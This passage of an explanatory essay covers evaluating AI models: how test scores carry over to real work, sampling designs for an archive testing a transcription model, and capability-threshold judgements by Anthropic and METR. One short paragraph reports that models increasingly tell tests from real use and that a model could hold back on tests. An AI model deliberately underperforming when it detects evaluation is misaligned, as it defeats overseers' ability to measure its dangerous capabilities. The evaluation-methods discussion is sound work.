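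When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56% of cases. People using them did so in less than 45%, no better than the control group.

The information was lost at two points. People often didn't mention important symptoms, so a relevant condition came up in only about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations. Many people then left that condition out of their final answer, perhaps because the models mentioned several possibilities and the participants couldn't tell which were right. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words and received opposite advice.

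Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results did not predict well how people would do. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only with simulated users would therefore have missed much of the problem.

But people can also make a system more useful. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September figures needed human intervention. So the agents and researchers together completed more than twice as many as the agents did alone. Unlike the people in the medical trial, an AI researcher can usually recognise a bad answer and knows what to ask for next.

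### Where gains on tests carried over

A study in Kenya supports this explanation. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some of the clinicians had an assistant based on GPT-4o that checked their notes and warned them about possible mistakes. These clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. GPT-4o was also one of the models in the British trial. The two studies differ in many other ways, but a model's medical knowledge can clearly be useful in a real clinic. In Nairobi, professionals supplied the facts and decided what to do with the advice.

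There are also examples in AI research. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. EconoTimes describes a survey that posed a hypothetical choice, in which the median OpenAI researcher said they would rather give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, than lose the coding agents. People don't always act as they say they would in surveys, but they would be unlikely to give that answer about a useless tool.

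METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the broadest attempt to measure the overall effect. Its main conclusion, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to three times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research is probably responsible for most of the increase. If so, AI systems that do well on tests have also made research faster. But the measure of progress is itself based on benchmark scores, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

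Some people argue that there is little point in measuring these gaps because the next generation of models will close them. Three of the measurements above support this. Developers went from losing time with AI to probably saving it, METR's ratings for designing evaluations went up, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours. METR also found in 2025 that agents were improving about as fast on its messier tasks as on its tidier ones.

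But the gap closes only if performance at work improves faster than performance on tests. The same curve-fitting as before puts the horizon for OpenAI's research tasks at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a 2.6-fold increase. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon on its tests would grow almost fourfold over the same seven months. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. If they assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, the true growth was faster. The figures show rapid progress at real work, but no sign yet that it is catching up with progress on the tests.

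### Which differences cost most

Nobody can rank these differences exactly, because the studies measured them on different scales. Only two of the comparisons come close to isolating a single difference. METR had a program and human reviewers judge the same code, and Bean and colleagues gave the same medical cases to models alone and to people using those models. In both, the test score was respectable but the result was poor by the standard that mattered to users. The studies of research tasks changed several things at once. Answering an open research question has a vaguer goal, slower feedback and a higher standard than repairing a program, and we can't tell which of these hurt the models most.

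Performance tended to fall furthest where the people who wrote the test had already done part of the job, by picking out the relevant symptoms, stating the goal precisely or deciding in advance what would count as success. At work, the system or its user has to do these things. I expect this pattern to hold for many kinds of work, but the sizes of the drops are much less likely to carry over, because most of the figures come from software and AI research and several of the models are years old. It would be a mistake to discount a 2026 model's score on some other test by an amount similar to the fall METR found, from 38% to zero.

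Transcribing a court record is a short task with a fairly clear goal, so the failures at open-ended research are a small concern for the archive. Missing context is a bigger one, because the staff know abbreviations and local names that they may never have written down. Who checks the transcriptions also matters. A palaeographer could correct the model's mistakes, much as OpenAI's researchers help their agents, but a volunteer who can't read the handwriting would be no better than the patients in the British trial at judging when to believe the model.

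## Choosing the tasks to test

The archive can replace much of this guesswork by testing the model on its own records. Suppose the archive can pay a palaeographer to transcribe 60 pages, and the staff will compare those transcriptions with the model's. The 60 pages can give a decent estimate of the model's success rate or a badly misleading one, depending on how the archivist picks them.

### Eight steps

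1. Write down the claim, such as "The model transcribes at least 95% of our 10,000 records acceptably, with one run per page." The archivist also has to define "acceptably", perhaps as every surname, date and sum of money correct and at most three other wrong words. Otherwise people tend to adjust the claim to fit the results. The cost is an argument among the staff, some of whom may want the original spelling while others only want to search for names.

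2. List the target tasks, or describe them if no list exists. The archive can number its pages. A company that wants to know how a model would handle next year's customer complaints has to use last year's and accept the risk that they will differ. A list stops the archivist from testing only the volumes that happen to be in the reading room, but compiling one can be slow.

3. Divide the list by how hard the tasks are and what they demand. The archivist uses three groups: clear pages (60% of the records), poor pages (30%) and damaged pages (10%). A further group could hold tables of fines, which require an understanding of layout. Grouping guards against an unlucky draw with hardly any damaged pages, and it shows where the failures are. But someone has to sort the pages, and every extra group leaves fewer test pages for the others.

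4. Draw at random within each group. People otherwise pick pages that interest them, and nobody knows how those compare with the rest. The cost is time spent fetching and transcribing dull pages. Bloom chose his 68 Erdős conjectures by judgement, so GPT-6 Astra's 3% is not an estimate for all 652 open problems. Seven of the conjectures also concern the same kind of object, Sidon sets, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that one new insight could conceivably settle all seven.

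5. Include easy tasks. A model with a jagged profile may fail on pages that look trivial, and clear pages make up most of the archive. These tests can seem like a waste of money, because the model will pass most of them. Developers of benchmarks sometimes go to the other extreme and discard every task that a leading model solves. shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, explains why this misleads. If the model fails 30% of the candidate tasks and the developer keeps only those, it scores 0%. A new model that is no better, but makes its mistakes independently, would score 70%. Real models' mistakes do overlap, so the jump would be smaller, but some of it would still be an illusion.

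6. Fix the tasks, the number of attempts, the budget and the grading rules before running the model. If the archivist can rerun a bad page or drop it as unfair, the success rate will drift upwards. The cost is flexibility. A page may turn out to be blank, for example, so the archivist needs a rule for replacing pages, also written in advance.

7. Use tasks with no published answers, to guard against contamination. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Researchers can contribute their own data and get back a comparison of leading models. Secret tasks are expensive to make, and outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Adamczewski and Bloom avoid the need for secrecy by using problems that nobody has solved. The archive can do the same, since a page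 that nobody has transcribed has no transcription to leak.

8. Report every result, including pages for which the model returned nothing. This guards against reporting bias, at the cost of some embarrassment. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran a model on a fixed sample of 100 competition problems and on rewritten versions of them. It returned valid solutions to 89 of the originals but only 79 of one set of rewrites. They reported the gaps and left them out of the comparison, which is fair if the connection failed at random but too generous if the model ran out of time on the hardest problems. The archive should count a missing transcription as a failure, because its visitors would have nothing to read.

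### The archive's result

The archivist draws 20 pages from each group and runs the model once on each.

| Pages | Share of records | Tested | Acceptable | Success rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 20 | 19 | 95% | 0.57 |
| Poor | 30% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.21 |
| Damaged | 10% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0.03 |

The last column adds up to 0.81. This is the *stratified estimate*, which weights each group's success rate by the group's share of the records:

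$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}.$$

Here $W_h$ is the share of records in group $h$, $\hat p_h$ is the success rate in that group and $n_h$ is the number of pages tested. For the archive, the sum under the root is

$$0.36\times\frac{0.0475}{20} + 0.09\times\frac{0.21}{20} + 0.01\times\frac{0.21}{20} = 0.0019,$$

so the standard error is 0.044. The raw score of 39 out of 60 is only 65%, because damaged pages are a third of the test but a tenth of the archive.

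An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate runs from 72% to 90%. It relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable for groups of 20. Starting from a uniform prior in each group instead gives an interval of about 68% to 86%. Both intervals exclude the claimed 95%.

At these rates the model would get about 1,900 records wrong: 300 clear, 900 poor and 700 damaged. Nearly half of these would come from pages of middling difficulty, which the vendor's demonstration didn't include.

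A model that gets only 30% of damaged pages perfect could still have produced the three perfect pages in that demonstration. If the vendor had picked three damaged pages in advance and run the model once on each, all three would have come out perfect only 2.7% of the time. But if the vendor had run the model on ten damaged pages and shown the best three, all three would have been perfect 62% of the time. With 20 pages to choose from, that rises to 96%.

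The vendor may also have known which kinds of damage the model can handle. If it always reads water-stained pages correctly and never reads torn ones correctly, a demonstration with three stained pages will succeed every time, even if the success rate for all damaged pages is 30%. The 30% is also uncertain, because six successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate of up to 52%. At that rate, the model would read all three pages correctly one time in seven even if they were picked in advance.

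### How to share out the pages

Testing equal numbers of pages from each group gives the archivist 20 damaged pages to learn from, although damaged pages are only a tenth of the archive. Dividing the 60 pages in proportion to the size of the groups (36, 18 and 6) would give almost the same standard error, 0.043, but only six damaged pages. Drawing 60 pages from the whole archive without any groups would give a standard error of 0.051, and it would take about 81 such pages to match the precision of the grouped sample.

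*Neyman allocation* gives the smallest possible standard error by making the number of pages tested in each group proportional to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. Larger groups and groups with more mixed results get more pages. For the archive, that means 25 clear, 26 poor and 9 damaged pages, and a standard error of 0.041. The archivist would have to know the success rates beforehand to calculate this allocation, and a wrong guess can raise the standard error by more than a correct one would lower it.

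In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both effects. They took collections of AI answers that people had already judged, hid the judgements, and revealed only those that each sampling method selected. They first sorted the answers into groups using an automatic score for each answer.

Sorting into ten groups by score and sampling from them in proportion lowered the mean squared error. Without the groups, the error was 7% to 62% higher for estimates of which answers people preferred. For estimates of how often a cited source supported an answer, it was nearly three times as high in the most extreme case.

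Sampling more heavily where the scores suggested that people's judgements would vary was risky. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect ranged from halving the error to raising it by 72%. In the worst case, the scores indicated that one group of answers was almost certainly good, so the method cut that group's sample from 25 to five, but people had rejected 23% of those answers. An archivist could make the same mistake by assuming that clear pages were nearly always right and testing only a handful.

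Sorting the pages badly does much less harm. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores so that the groups meant nothing, the error was about the same as with no groups. This is reassuring, because what looks hard to people may not be hard for the model. NIST found that question writers' difficulty labels for a set of graduate-level science questions were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 language models. If the archivist's groups are useless, the estimate will be less precise but still unbiased, because the draw within each group was random.

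But using too many groups can make the estimate less accurate. In a collection already divided into four kinds of task, splitting each kind into ten score groups left 30 of the 40 groups with only two of the 100 judgements each. Five groups per kind gave a more accurate estimate.

The archivist could sort a random sample of 500 pages, rather than all 10,000, and draw the test pages from that sample. The shares of 60%, 30% and 10% would then be estimates, but the standard error would rise only from 0.044 to 0.045.

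### Correcting predictions from a similar task

The newspaper test can still be useful if the archivist makes predictions from it and then measures how wrong they are. Suppose the test recorded how well the model read newspaper pages with different amounts of fading and clutter. The archivist uses these results to predict the model's chance of success on each court record, and the predictions average 0.93 over the whole archive.

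The palaeographer then checks 60 pages drawn at random from all the records. The predictions for those pages average 0.92, but the model transcribes only 48 of them acceptably, or 0.80. The predictions are therefore 0.12 too high on average, and taking 0.12 from 0.93 gives a corrected estimate of 0.81. In general,

$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{j\in S}(y_j - f_j),$$

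where $f_i$ is the prediction for page $i$, $N$ is the number of pages in the archive, and $S$ is the random sample of $n$ pages. The result $y_j$ is 1 if the model succeeded on page $j$ and 0 if it failed.

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) extended it from averages to other quantities, such as medians. They proved that the confidence intervals are valid however bad the predictions are, as long as the predictions were made without using the sampled results. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a correction of this kind was also the method that still worked for stronger models.

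When every page in the archive has a prediction, the standard error is roughly $\sqrt{\text{Var}(y-f)/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{\text{Var}(y)/n}$ for the sample alone. The correction therefore saves effort only if the predictions differ from page to page and tend to be higher where the model succeeds. If the archivist predicts 0.93 for every page because that was the newspaper score, the corrected estimate is 0.93 − (0.93 − 0.80) = 0.80. This is the success rate in the sample, and it would be the same whatever the newspaper score was.

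*PPI++* (2023) points out that poor predictions can even make the interval wider than it would be with the sample alone. Its remedy is to multiply every prediction by a weight $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 removes the predictions from the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate remains unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the predictions are biased.

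With the best weight, the variance is $1-\rho^2$ times that of the plain sample, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and results. At a correlation of 0.3, the 60 pages would give an estimate as precise as a plain sample of 66 pages. The equivalent would be 80 pages at 0.5 and 167 at 0.8. Estimating the weight from the same 60 pages adds some noise, so the real gains would be a little smaller.

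Much of this gain overlaps with the gain from dividing the pages into groups. Suppose a forecast used only whether a page was clear, poor or damaged, and gave the right success rate for each group. Its correlation with the results would be 0.52, which makes 60 pages as informative as 82 would be without the forecast. Sampling the three groups in proportion gives the same benefit with no forecast. Similarly, once Liu and colleagues had sorted answers into ten groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Forecasts are worth making if they can distinguish pages within a group, such as poor pages the model can read from poor pages it can't, or if the archivist can't sort the pages before sampling them.

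### More pages or more runs

Repeated runs add little precision, but once the palaeographer has transcribed a page, running the model on it again is cheap. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs per task:

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\times\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

Here $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same task, $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks, $c_p$ is the cost of a new task and $c_g$ is the cost of a run. On their programming problems, the ratio of the variances was about 0.28.

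Suppose a reference transcription costs $10, a run costs 10 cents and a program marks the results. If court records vary as the programming problems did, about five runs per page is best. Five runs on each of 60 pages would cost $24 more than one run each and narrow the interval by about 9%, while spending the $24 on two more pages would narrow it by about 2%. But if a person has to mark every transcription, runs are no longer cheap, and one run per page is best.

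Repeating every task by default can waste most of the available model calls. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways to allocate a fixed number of calls on a test where differences between items caused about 80% of the variance. Calling the model three times on every item gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as an allocation planned from a small pilot. The planned allocation included every available item before trying different prompts.

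The balance changes when only the tasks on the list matter. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider a plan to run 880 programming tasks five times each when there is money for only 1,100 runs. They ran every task once and a random 220 of them a second time, choosing all the runs before seeing any results. The second runs show how often two runs of the same task disagree. If disagreements are rare, the missing runs would probably have agreed too, so the interval can be narrower.

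The interval was narrower on average than with 1,100 runs picked at random from the whole plan for 15 of 16 model configurations, and the median reduction was 31%. But it covers only those 880 tasks, so it would not help the archive, which wants to know about pages it hasn't tested.

### Adaptive testing

*Adaptive testing* chooses each task in the light of the results so far, in order to learn as much as possible from it. Under the item response formula used earlier for difficulty, a task adds this much information about a system's ability:

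$$I = a^2P(1-P),$$

where $a$ is the task's discrimination and $P$ is the system's chance of success. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Information is greatest when the system has an even chance. With $a = 1$, a page that matches the model's ability adds 0.25, and a page four units easier adds only 0.018, so the archivist would learn as much from one matched page as from 14 of the easy ones.

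The test begins with a task of medium difficulty. After each result, a program re-estimates the system's ability and picks the most informative remaining task. The test stops after a fixed number of tasks or when the standard error of the estimate is small enough.

This can save a lot of testing. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used an average of 41 questions from a test of 5,600. Their ability estimates differed from the full test's by 0.16 on average, on a scale from about −3 for models that are nearly guessing to about 3 for very capable ones. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tracked models during training. On one large benchmark, their scores were steadier than scores from random questions and better predicted a model's rank on a related test, with a fiftieth as many questions.

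Both methods need a model of task difficulty fitted to the results of other systems. Hofmann and colleagues used 102 language models, and Li and colleagues used more than 3,000. The archive has no earlier results on its records, so it could not use either method.

Even where results exist, adaptive testing could miss a jagged profile entirely, because it assumes that a system able to solve hard tasks will solve easier ones and stops setting easy tasks after a few successes. Li and colleagues also remove questions that more than 95% of models answer correctly, and questions on which success has little to do with a model's total score. This is sensible for ranking models, but it removes some of the questions that would reveal an unexpected failure.

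Li and colleagues checked their difficulty model against the data and found an acceptable or good fit on all five tests they used. The difficulty estimates also carried over reasonably well to newer models and to unfamiliar model families. However, a difficulty model that fits thousands of AI systems may still fit the next one badly. An assessor can check this by adding some randomly drawn tasks and comparing the results with the difficulty model's predictions. Only the raw score on these random tasks estimates a success rate, because the adaptive part of the test keeps selecting tasks that the system has about an even chance of solving.

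### Variants of a solved case

The vendor's three pages can still be a starting point for new tests. A *variant* changes the surface details of a solved case but requires the same skills. A model that can do the work should still succeed on the variant, but one that had memorised the answer would fail. A palaeographer could copy out one of the pages in the same cramped hand with different names and dates, then fade the ink to match. Looking for another page by the same clerk in a similar condition would take less work.

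Hao and colleagues made variants of 1,051 Putnam competition problems from 1938 to 2024. Four variants of each problem only renamed the variables, for instance as unrelated nouns or strings of random letters. A fifth changed the setting and the answer but kept the plan of the proof. For example, they rewrote a problem about a buoy made of two cones to have a single cone.

Renaming lowered the 18 models' accuracy by at most a few percentage points. Rewriting lowered the strongest models' accuracy by 12 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, fell from 78.4% to 63.5%.

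Many of the rewritten problems were harder than the originals, so the larger drop doesn't necessarily show that the models had memorised solutions or could not adapt them. Hao and colleagues had a language model compare the difficulty of each pair without telling it which problem was the original. It judged 487 of the rewrites harder and 27 easier. On the other 537 pairs, the average drop was 3.4 points, compared with about ten points over the whole set. The models had scored below their average on the originals in those pairs, so the drop shrank less as a proportion of the original score, from about 35% to 16%. An assessor who makes variants should likewise have someone compare the difficulty of the versions without telling them which one the model has already solved.

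A lucky success can also look like memorisation. If the model reads a page correctly half the time and the vendor shows one of the successes, the model will fail on an equally difficult variant half the time. In Hao and colleagues' main test, the median model missed 40% of the renamed problems whose originals it had solved. The models tried each problem only once, so they would probably have missed some of the originals on a second attempt. An assessor can rerun the original alongside its variants to find out how much of the loss comes from the change.

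Success on several variants is good evidence that the model did not simply copy the answer. But it shows little about how well the model handles damaged pages in general, because all the variants share the features of a single page, which the vendor chose.

### When only five hard tasks are affordable

Suppose a damaged page takes a palaeographer a whole day and the archive can pay for only five. With 20 clear pages, 20 poor pages and five damaged ones, and the same success rates as before, the standard error of the overall estimate rises only from 0.044 to 0.047, because damaged pages are a small part of the archive. If the archive tested no damaged pages at all, results from the other two groups would still place the overall rate between 78% (if the model failed on every damaged page) and 88% (if it succeeded on every one), before allowing for sampling error.

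Five pages provide much less information about damaged pages as a group. By the exact limits given earlier, five successes are compatible with a success rate as low as 55%, and five failures with a rate as high as 45%. The five pages, like the single record that tested the language hypothesis, are best used to decide between possibilities that are far apart. Suppose the vendor expects the model to read 90% of damaged pages correctly and the archivist suspects 30%. The model would get at least four of the five right 92% of the time if the vendor is right, and 3% of the time if the archivist is. Five pages are not enough to distinguish 30% from 50%, because a model with a 50% success rate would get three or more right only half the time.

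To keep the few pages from all testing the same thing, the archivist could list five kinds of damage, such as faded ink, water stains and torn edges, and draw one page at random from each. If some kinds are much more common than others, their results should count for more in the estimate.

The palaeographer should also mark each line separately. If pages were marked as a whole, a page with one wrong surname and a page of nonsense would both fail, but a staff member who knows the local names might be able to correct the first in a minute.

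## Deciding when only a few results are available

Sometimes people can't get a proper sample and have to decide based on five results. How useful those results are depends on the decision.

Suppose the archive also wants to put its scans online. In some adoption cases, a clerk inked over the mother's name, and the archive has promised to keep those names secret. The archivist needs to know whether someone with an AI model could recover the names from the scans.

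A single recovered name would show that the model has the capability, as long as the name matched the sealed register, the model hadn't guessed it from the rest of the page, and the scans had stayed offline. *Ruling in* a capability requires showing only that one such case exists.

To promise that the names are safe, the archivist has to rule out the capability, which is harder. The model's failures are evidence of this only if the tests were representative and the elicitation was good. If the archivist tries only the thickest blots, the model may still be able to read names under thinner ones. If the archivist uploads an ordinary scan, a determined genealogist may get the model to read more by raising the contrast first.

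### What five failures are worth

Suppose the archivist starts with a 20% belief that the model has the capability, and thinks a capable model would recover each name with probability 0.3. An incapable model always fails. The archivist tries five names and the model fails on all of them. The chance that it is capable is now

$$\frac{0.2\times0.7^5}{0.2\times0.7^5+0.8} \approx 0.04.$$

If poor elicitation halved a capable model's chance of success on each name to 0.15, it would fail five times in a row 44% of the time, and five failures would leave a 10% chance that a model is capable. Eleven failures under poor elicitation would provide as much evidence as five under good elicitation.

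Suppose that exposing the names would be nine times as bad as keeping harmless scans offline. If $p$ is the chance that the model is capable, publishing has an expected loss of $9p$ and withholding has an expected loss of $1-p$. These are equal at $p = 0.10$, so the archive should withhold the scans if $p$ is higher than that and publish them if it is lower.

| | Good elicitation | Poor elicitation |
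|---|---|---|
| Chance that a capable model recovers each name | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Chance that it fails on all five | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Chance that the model is capable, after five failures | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Expected cost of publishing | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Expected cost of withholding | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The archive should publish if the elicitation was good. If it was poor, the reasons for publishing and withholding are about equally strong, and any further doubt should lead the archive to withhold. So the archivist needs to find out how good the elicitation was before arguing about anything else.

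The calculation also assumes the five failures are independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the scanning software turned every dark area solid black, so that no model could have recovered anything. Five failures then leave an 8% chance that the model is capable if elicitation was otherwise good, and a 12% chance if it was poor. More failures from the same scanner could not bring the chance below about 5%. The archivist would learn more from a different scanner than from a sixth name.

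AI developers have a similar worry about their own tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that recognised the tests and held back would fail them all for the same reason, however many there were.

### A threshold judged from a staff survey

Developers face the problem of ruling out a capability when they decide whether a new model has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards or closer scrutiny. They usually publish the decision in a *system card*, a document about the model's tests and risks, and sometimes in a separate risk report.

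In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

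Five of the 16 participants first gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

Even 16 clear answers would have ruled out very little, because an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. The decision in the adoption example changes at 10%, so a tick in that box couldn't have settled it. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers also tends to bias the result in one direction, although METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. The table containing the question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may also have encouraged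 low answers.

METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI helps them. The developers in its 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally and letting staff give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "less than 1%".

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own test results and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Months of public use are good evidence for ruling out a capability, because users try far more approaches than a developer's testers can. But this evidence arrives only after the release, so it can't help a developer decide whether to release the model. Mowshowitz came to a similar view in *Claude Opus 4.6*, when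 the model was new. He thought Anthropic was right to release it but that its process for deciding on releases was "breaking down".

### Thresholds judged by comparison

In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic described the model's ability at AI research as comparable to that of the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and "not close to substituting for" the company's own researchers and engineers. It judged that the model did not cross the threshold. Anthropic reasoned from comparison more explicitly when it assessed alignment risk, the risk of harm from the model's own misdirected behaviour. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had assessed as very low, and showed no new worrying properties, so Anthropic assessed its risk as very low too.

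Comparing a new model with one already in wide use is a reasonable way to save effort, because a model that is no stronger will probably not do anything much worse. But if the earlier judgement was wrong, the new one probably is too. Small gains can also add up unnoticed. If testers evaluate one model and then call each of the next five releases "comparable" to its predecessor, when each is actually 10% better, the fifth is 61% better than the model they originally tested.

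Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) compares the model with a trend as well as with the staff, describing its ability to accelerate the company's research as "in line with current trends". This is evidence against a sudden jump, but weaker evidence that the model is below a fixed threshold, because a steadily rising trend will eventually cross one.

The card also shows the difference between ruling a capability in and ruling one out. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but made this second judgement "with some uncertainty". It had already called the same judgement about Fable 5 "much less clear" than for previous models.

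### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research drew on much more evidence than a survey, but the evidence was mixed and readers can see only part of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

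| Evidence | What it indicated | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A combined index of benchmark scores | Progress 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 1.1 to 2.9 times under other analyses, and 1.4 times with other developers' models included |
| Informal polls of staff | Staff 12 times faster at their own work | People voted with emoji, and faster work need not mean better models |
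| Interviews | AI let people try many more ideas | One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor |
| Redacted internal measures | Not public | Readers can't check them |

Most of the METR team settled on the twofold speedup mentioned earlier, which applies only to well-specified tasks. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. They attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but described this judgement as substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast.

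The benchmark figure depends on a few models. Mowshowitz notes that recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Counting only public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with no lasting change in the trend. The 95% interval also understates the overall uncertainty, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it leaves out the choice of which models to include.

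Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how the polls and the main estimate could both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of the algorithms' speedup, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find.

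That is close to the polls' 12, but it supports them only weakly, because Cotra says that much higher or lower figures are plausible. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also disputed an earlier fourfold figure, arguing that it was very unlikely to be right if it meant that AI was as useful as having staff do everything four times as fast.

### How close is close enough?

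The estimate matters because Anthropic has set a threshold close to it. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

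METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and Brinsa mentions that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025. Measured against the fastest earlier rate, the increase could be well below a factor of two. Because the central estimate is near two and the range is so wide, the available evidence isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold.

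The rule of weighting each error by its harm still gives an answer. If failing to notice that Anthropic has crossed the threshold is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should act once the chance that it has crossed exceeds 10%, and the chance here is surely higher than that. Someone who thinks the two errors are equally harmful would wait for the chance to pass 50%, though both people may agree entirely about the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses catastrophic risk separately from whether the threshold has been crossed. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

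Because of the redactions, anyone outside Anthropic has to decide how much to trust METR. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw all of it could disagree. It helps that METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used free access to the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes its conclusion more persuasive than one that confirmed what the team already believed.

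### Acting as if the capability were there

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" biological capability anyway and added the corresponding safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because testing could not rule out that the models could provide this kind of help.

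The adoption example shows why this can be right. When missing a capability would do far more harm than a false alarm, a developer should add safeguards even if the capability is probably absent. Waiting for conclusive evidence is also risky, because evidence about the risks of AI appears slowly while the models improve quickly. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and also warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

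The same arithmetic can support an argument against making caution a habit. Suppose a developer considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so it should act whenever the chance of the capability is above 1%. Starting from 20%, five failures under good elicitation lower the chance only to 4%, so the developer will add the safeguards whatever the five tests show. It would need nine failures in a row to decide otherwise. If it can run only five tests and won't look for other evidence, it might as well not run them. If every new model gets the label, nobody can use the label to tell a model that helped a novice in a test from one that nobody had time to test properly.

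Unneeded safeguards also do some harm. Anthropic acknowledges that the filters on Fable 5.1 block some harmless requests. A developer tired of false alarms may be tempted to raise the threshold, but a threshold that rises whenever a model approaches it gives no warning.

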